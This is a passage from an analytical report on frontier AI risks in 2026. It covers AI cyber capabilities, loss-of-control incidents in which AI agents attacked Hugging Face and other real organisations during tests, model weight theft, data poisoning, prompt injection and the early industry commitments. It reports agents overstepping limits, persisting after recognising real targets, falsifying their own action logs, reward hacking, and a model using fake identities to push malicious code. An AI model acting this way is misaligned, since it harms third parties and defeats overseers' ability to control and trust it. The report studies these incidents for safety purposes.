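US intelligence agencies also tested Mythos through Glasswing. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The public has only Warner's second-hand account, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

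An unnamed US official gave Finley (2026) a more modest account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. If this is right, Warner's "broke into" conflates finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them. The specialists in NDTV Profit's report add that this was a controlled exercise to find weaknesses, and SC Media calls the Senate claim unverified.

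Nobody has said publicly which systems Mythos examined or how it found the flaws. This makes even the official's version hard to judge, because a model that testers place inside a network has a much easier task than a foreign spy outside it.

Other sceptics question whether Mythos is unusually capable. In June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company switched them off for all customers. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. In their letter, quoted by the Associated Press, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories use AI models in their own security work and had an interest in keeping access. If they are right, the order did less to hinder attackers than the Senate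 claim would suggest, and the ability is too widespread for one company's restrictions to control.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The signatories objected to the order because defenders use the same ability as attackers. A software company that finds a flaw in its own product before anyone else can fix it for every customer. AISI had several frontier models look for flaws in a staging copy of its own systems, which had the same defences as the live version, and all of the models found weaknesses worth fixing. Defenders also have some advantages, such as access to their own source code and the chance to test a product before selling it.

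The time it takes to patch software favours attackers. Someone who finds a flaw can start work on an exploit at once, whereas the defender has to write a patch (a correction to the software), test it and send it out, and then every customer has to install it. AI can speed up the writing and testing, but a hospital, for example, still has to decide when it can restart its computers without disrupting care, and check that the update hasn't broken anything else. Releasing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw in older versions. If AI models help them exploit that flaw sooner, customers who could once wait a month to install a patch without being attacked may no longer be able to.

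If models eventually find nearly all the serious flaws in a program before its release, defenders could end up better off than they were before AI. The difficult period is when models find flaws in existing software faster than its owners can fix them.

Glasswing and OpenAI's restrictions on models it rates High or Critical for cyber risk are based on the idea that access to the best models could give defenders a head start. The head start is short. AISI estimates that one open-weight model it tested is four to seven months behind the frontier. The model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on narrow tasks, and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on the cyber ranges. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An organisation that needs a year to replace a vulnerable system should therefore expect attackers to have unrestricted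 use of models close to today's best before it finishes.

Some systems will never be patched because their manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or gone out of business, as can happen with old hospital scanners and factory controllers. Replacing such a machine can cost far more than replacing a program. Owners can disconnect these machines from the wider network and monitor them closely, but this makes them less useful. An AI model that finds a flaw in one of them therefore helps an attacker much more than it helps the machine's owner.

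### AI discoveries and encryption

Encryption poses the patching problem on a much larger scale. It scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Two methods built on such problems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, protect most web traffic. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind both, so governments have been urging organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. A faster way to solve either problem on ordinary computers would weaken every system that relies on it, and organisations would have to replace the method everywhere.

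On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA sounded more alarmed in a separate release that day, which CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes as calling the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

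The two statements are compatible. A threat can be serious without being both immediate and widespread, for example if an attack works only against certain systems or needs more computing power than anyone has today. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the agencies were answering different questions. Spies are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Information that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk today even if the attack that exposes it is ten years away. Upgrading will not protect copies that an adversary already has.

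The government has not said what the companies found. On 30 November, two days before the warning, Anthropic had published theoretical work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Many readers linked it to the warning, but a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Outside cryptographers considered the published work interesting but no threat to encryption in use.

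*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses about the secret findings. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. He pointed out that cryptographers often call a system "broken" if any method of attack beats trying every key, even if that method is still far too slow to use. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

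*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. This is only limited reassurance, because the relevant findings are secret. NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum methods and would soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring older methods. It did not name any algorithm at risk.

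Officials advise organisations to upgrade regardless of what the discoveries turn out to be, but many are far behind. ITPro cites a report in which only 27% of companies were set to deploy the necessary protections in time. Soghoian worries about a panicked upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing computers for the year 2000. It would cost more than a planned upgrade and could take important systems offline. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that their owners cannot fix straight away.

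## AI systems acting outside their developers' control

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, during tests of their hacking ability. This differs from attacks in which hackers and spies use AI models against targets they have chosen. People disagree about whether the incidents were early cases of loss of control or the result of badly built tests.

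### Degrees of loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on whether the loss has to be permanent. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU's code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not count under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the user easily regained control.

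Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead of a single definition:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can stop it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and stopping it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, meaning human extinction.

An event's place on this scale depends on its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people it harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more damage and to stop the damage it has already started. For example, if an AI agent released a contagious pathogen, its operator might switch the agent off in a minute and still face an epidemic.

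Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They took this threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. They had already searched 130 works for scenarios detailed enough to estimate the damage in dollars. They found 12, four of which end in human extinction, and the least damaging would cost about $30 billion. The literature they reviewed therefore contains little about small failures, which the incidents of 2026 appear to be.

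Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so readers of their chart cannot distinguish a disaster that ends quickly from a smaller one that nobody can stop. They also left out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI systems, because the costs are too uncertain to estimate.

### What has to go wrong

For an AI system to cause this kind of harm, it has to act in ways people did not authorise. It also needs the ability to do damage and access to something it can damage, and the people responsible have to miss the problem or notice it too late.

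An AI system can depart from what its developers intended without being hostile or having a long-term plan. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing the task as intended. This is called reward hacking, and it is one form of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers wanted. Stix and colleagues point out that an ordinary malfunction could also start a disaster, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger.

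The work summarised in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) holds that an AI system's access is easier to control today than its capabilities or inclinations, because researchers are still bad at measuring those. It recommends looking at where an organisation uses a system, what tools the system has and what it has permission to do with them. A model that drafts letters can do little harm even if it is badly misaligned, but the same model could do a lot with control of a power grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* acknowledges that limiting access may not be enough, because a capable system may expand its own access beyond what anyone gave it.

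### Why self-replication became an early test

Self-replication matters mainly because switching off an AI system would not stop any copies it had made on computers outside its developer's control. It was also one of the first loss-of-control abilities that evaluators could break into testable parts, and AI companies already mentioned it in their 2023 voluntary commitments.

To copy itself outside its developers' control, a model would have to obtain its own weights, get the money and computing power to run them, start the copy and keep it running. AISI tests these steps separately in simplified settings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on these tests at about 5% in 2023 and about 60% in 2025.

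A real attempt would need every step to work, so its chance of success could be well below the 60% success rate on the separate parts. Four independent steps that each succeeded 60% of the time would all succeed only about 13% of the time. Real companies also check customers' identities and notice unpaid bills. AISI tells the model to carry out each step, so the tests measure ability, not inclination. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026.

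### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Each ExploitGym task requires a model to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

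Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

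Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not produce the hidden data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the correct answers another way, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated grader would reject answers obtained the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

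Transcripts show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" but continued because the attack might help reach the goal. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused, and it describes the activity as malicious in an extract that a reader quotes under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum version of the report.

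Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. The reasoning the investigators read was about deceiving the automated grader, not people. But people use the same kind of record to oversee agents, so tampering would weaken human oversight too.

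The message board also gave the project some of the persistence that evaluators associate with self-replication. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent then helped direct hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent would not have ended the project, even though no model had copied its weights.

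OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the evaluation, but they decided it did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded the service that hosted the board, and the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber evaluations three days later, and the managers handling the failure did not realise what the messages meant. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

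The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

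### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK's institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

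| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs of a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
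| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company later found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January and that nobody discovered it until August. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

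On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The actions were closely connected, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

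In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

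AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

The two largest incidents are unlikely to have been publicity stunts. Hugging Face detected and disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and AISI is a government body that sells no models. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators had suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

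### Early loss of control or poor containment?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had false information. On this reading, the remedy is mostly better engineering, which means sealing the test environment, checking that every task has a solution, stating the limits clearly and monitoring the agents as they work.

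OpenAI has some experimental support for this view. It built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that the setting matters a great deal. But a hundredfold fall from, say, one break-in every 20 runs would still leave one every 2,000, which is less reassuring when a company runs huge numbers of agents.

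Others think the breach revealed something about the models themselves. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly routine and for publishing almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", so the two sides disagree more about the breach's cause than about its seriousness.

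Poor containment explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why some carried on after recognising them as real or out of scope. Opus 4.7 did so with no other agents urging it on. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so the vague instructions were partly to blame. Impossible tasks are also only a partial explanation. AISI found that misconfigured prompts had led agents in some runs to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

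The two explanations also overlap, because faulty tasks during training can create lasting habits. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced it. In one case, an agent found a way to reach a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward. If breaking out is rewarded on thousands of faulty tasks, a model may learn to try it on tasks that work properly.

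To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers could give the same models the same tasks and change one condition at a time. For example, they could make every task solvable, state which systems are off limits or let agents report that a task is impossible. If the break-ins almost stopped, badly specified tasks would be the main cause. If agents kept attacking systems they had identified as real and forbidden, the cause would be something the models had learned. Anthropic's three incidents are weak evidence that newer models behave better. Only the most recent model stopped, but each model had a different task, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

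Finding the source of such a habit would require evidence from training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside researchers need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and search their training data. They could also train a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. No outside group has yet reported doing this for the Hugging Face model.

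Records from ordinary use would also help. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, which fits the containment explanation. But a lack of reports is weak evidence, because Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident in its own records. Laws may not fill this gap in reporting. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill introduced in July would require companies to report only events outside structured testing.

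All of these incidents look like deviations on Apollo's scale. People ended them within days or weeks, and no one has reported damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. They are still evidence about more serious forms of loss of control, because they show agents acting against recognised limits, cooperating without permission and going undetected for days or longer.

### AI systems that build AI systems

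Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces their successors. It could make the other risks worse, although it does not harm anyone directly. If models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks arrived sooner, there would be less time to screen DNA orders or replace vulnerable software. Evaluators would also have less time to test each model before the next one appears.

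Using agents for AI research also brings together the conditions for loss of control. An agent doing this work may need access to training code, large amounts of computing power and perhaps model weights. If it makes a harmful change to the training of the next model, whether by mistake or through reward hacking, that model could inherit the problem. People can also read a smaller share of the work as agents do more of it. Stix and colleagues therefore list AI research, critical infrastructure and the military as high-stakes settings for AI. The Hugging Face incident took place in a research environment, and the agents' later access to OpenAI's cluster is an example of what could go wrong in such a setting.

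Some researchers fear a feedback loop in which better models speed up AI research, which produces still better models. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on the parts of research that AI does not speed up. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project would be only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be just twice as fast, because people would still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for computers to finish them.

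The size of the effect is unclear from companies' own figures. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which would mean doing twice as much work in the same time. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today, but it is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions.

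Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. This criticism of Anthropic's evidence does not mean that the risk was high.

The Hugging Face investigation shows the benefits and limits of automated research. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. They say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The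 investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

If people have to check everything that AI researchers produce, checking limits the pace of the work, even if the models get faster. Accidents can also slow research. After the breach, OpenAI stopped all training of the model responsible and models derived from it, and delayed other large training runs. A company could go faster by checking less, but it would be more likely to miss the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's staff overlooked in May and June.

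## Theft of model weights and tampering with AI systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A spy or criminal with that kind of access might be able to copy a model's weights or interfere with the training of the next model. Theft gives the attacker a private copy of the system, while tampering changes a system that other people continue to use and trust.

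### What a thief gains

The most widely used study of weight theft, RAND (2024), concentrates on weights because they combine the computing power, data and research that make a frontier model expensive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

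A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of hackers misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which the company disrupted. It could not have disrupted them if the hackers had been running a stolen copy on their own computers. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Someone who stole those weights could remove the safeguards, as users of open-weight models can. Theft therefore worsens every misuse risk, because the same weights can help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack on a hospital.

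RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A theft that didn't end in a public leak might never become known. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

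### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by military force. It set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
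|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
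| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how much priority it gives to stealing the weights. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. A company could therefore need SL5 protection because a foreign government decides that AI is more important than it had thought, even if the company and its models have not changed.

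The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the size of frontier models' weights, which occupy terabytes of storage. Copying one terabyte takes less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team far more time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit incredibly useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

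They also disagreed about what would stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a rough guide to the effort a thief would need, and meeting a level's requirements does not guarantee stopping the attackers it is meant to stop. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first version of a standard for that level, but a company would still have to build a data centre that meets it.

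### How well the leading companies protect their models

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. In an account carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not independently verify the report and that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any other leading developer had reached the necessary level either. The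 exact rating is uncertain, but Anthropic's admission makes it hard to dismiss the broader conclusion that a capable state could probably steal its weights.

Stronger protection would slow the companies down. Rosen says they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. A company that adopts these restrictions on its own risks falling behind its competitors. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

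Securing the weights would still leave other valuable secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which an employee can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. A company cannot keep this knowledge in one secure place or slow its escape by limiting a network connection. A competitor can also imitate a model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The copy is usually imperfect.

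### Poisoned data, hidden instructions and insiders

RAND's levels cover theft and leave out most forms of tampering. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, classifies a broader range of attacks on AI systems. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, what access they have and which property of the system they want to violate. An attack on availability stops a system from working, one on integrity makes it behave wrongly, and one on privacy extracts information that it should not reveal.

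Data poisoning usually attacks integrity. Developers collect much of their training data from the internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish many pages that pair an unusual phrase with insecure code. A model trained on those pages might then write insecure code whenever a request contains the phrase. Ordinary testing could easily miss this backdoor because the testers would not know the phrase. Vassilev says in a presentation that attackers can induce failures by poisoning only about 0.001% of the data. In a collection of a billion pages, that would be 10,000 pages, which one person could produce with a program that generates web pages.

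Prompt injection targets a finished model and requires no access to its training. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably identify which instructions to follow. In direct injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In indirect injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model will read later. For example, an assistant that summarises a person's email might open a message containing an instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger. The stranger may get the invoices if the assistant can send email, but if it can only write summaries, the worst result is a bad summary.

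CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* distinguishes "white-box" attackers, who know everything about a system, from "black-box" attackers, who have only limited access. A black-box attacker who steals the weights can become nearly a white-box one. The thief can try millions of hidden instructions without the developer noticing, then use the best of them against the public version of the model.

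Developers can filter training data, mark outside text as untrusted and require a person to approve risky actions, but none of these measures gives complete protection. SecurityWeek reported that NIST warned in an earlier edition of its classification that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems. The 2025 edition describes the uses and limits of each defence, and those limits are another reason to restrict a system's permissions.

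Insiders can get around many of these defences because they already have legitimate access. An employee might copy weights, alter training data or switch off a monitoring tool, either for personal reasons or because an outsider has paid or threatened them. A foreign agency can also try to get one of its own people hired. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but SL2 offers no protection against them. SL3 requires companies to log and review sensitive actions and to have more than one person authorise them. The same precautions make sense for AI agents that work on training code.

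### Open weights and the gap with closed models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so guarding a copy against theft is pointless. Someone can still tamper with the weights and upload the altered copy under a familiar name, so users need to check that they have the developer's original file.

Releasing model weights openly has advantages. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can run an open-weight model privately, without sending their data to the developer. This could help a hospital or law firm, for example. Users can also adapt the model to their own work and pay only for computing power. The developer cannot change the model or take it away, which matters to anyone who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched them off in June. Some safety research, including work by AISI's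 Model Transparency team, also requires access to the weights.

Open models can be much cheaper too. AISI calculated that one attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, so its cost is not directly comparable. Low prices help both small security teams checking their own software and criminals.

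Defenders have already benefited from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware groups can. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but Delangue's argument has some force in cybersecurity, where one fix can protect every user of a program. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because no software update can make people immune to a new pathogen.

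The strongest objection to open release is that the developer cannot reverse it if the model proves more dangerous than expected. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped develop exploits without refusing.

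The danger an open release adds depends partly on how far the model trails the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that since January the leading open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5.

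AISI's July estimate of four to seven months applies only to cyber capabilities. AISI treats the seven-month figure, which comes from its simulated networks, as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of the cyber gap, from October, of six to seven months. That estimate used a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it does not prove that the gap has widened.

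All these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's general estimate, it would rise from four months to nearly eight. The comparison uses imperfect data, though, and AISI's setup probably made open models look slightly weaker than they are.

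The gap between closed and open models limits how long a company can keep a capability from attackers by protecting its weights. If a closed model can find flaws that no open model can, and open models lag by six months, attackers will be able to download a model of similar ability six months later even if the developer keeps the weights perfectly safe. A theft on the first day would give attackers that ability six months early, but a theft after five months would give it to them only one month early. Protection is therefore most valuable when a model is new, and a company that needs several years to reach SL4 or SL5 will be protecting later models rather than its current ones.

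This reasoning assumes that open developers keep catching up and keep publishing. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a developer withheld a model as too dangerous to publish, or removed its knowledge of pathogens before release, secure weights could keep those dangerous abilities from attackers for much longer. A state that wants the best model available also has a reason to steal each new one, even if an open equivalent will soon follow.

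## Which risks the early industry commitments addressed

Protecting unreleased model weights was one of eight promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep these voluntary promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

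The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the commitments. It lists commitments 1 and 2 under "safety", 3 and 4 under "security", and the other four under "trust".

| Commitment | Risk addressed | Action promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Misuse, national security threats, harm to society | Test models internally and with outside experts for major public releases |
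| 2. Sharing information | Dangerous new capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards | Set up or join a forum with other companies and work with governments |
| 3. Securing weights | Theft or leaks of unreleased weights, including by insiders | Limit access to staff who need it, detect insider threats, store weights securely |
| 4. Outside reporting | Weaknesses that remain after testing | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find them |
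| 5. Labelling | AI-generated sound and images that people take for real | Develop watermarks or records of origin, and tools to check them |
| 6. Public reporting | Use of a model for tasks it is unsuited to, unfairness | Publish capabilities, limits and test results for significant new models |
| 7. Research | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to children | Support safety research and the staff who handle abuse |
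| 8. Social benefit | None from AI itself | Build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change |

### The five subjects for red-teaming

Only the red-teaming commitment has a detailed list of dangers. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects in their tests:

- Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon.
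- Cyber capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities and exploiting them.
- The effects of system interaction and tool use, including the ability to control physical systems.
- The ability of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate".
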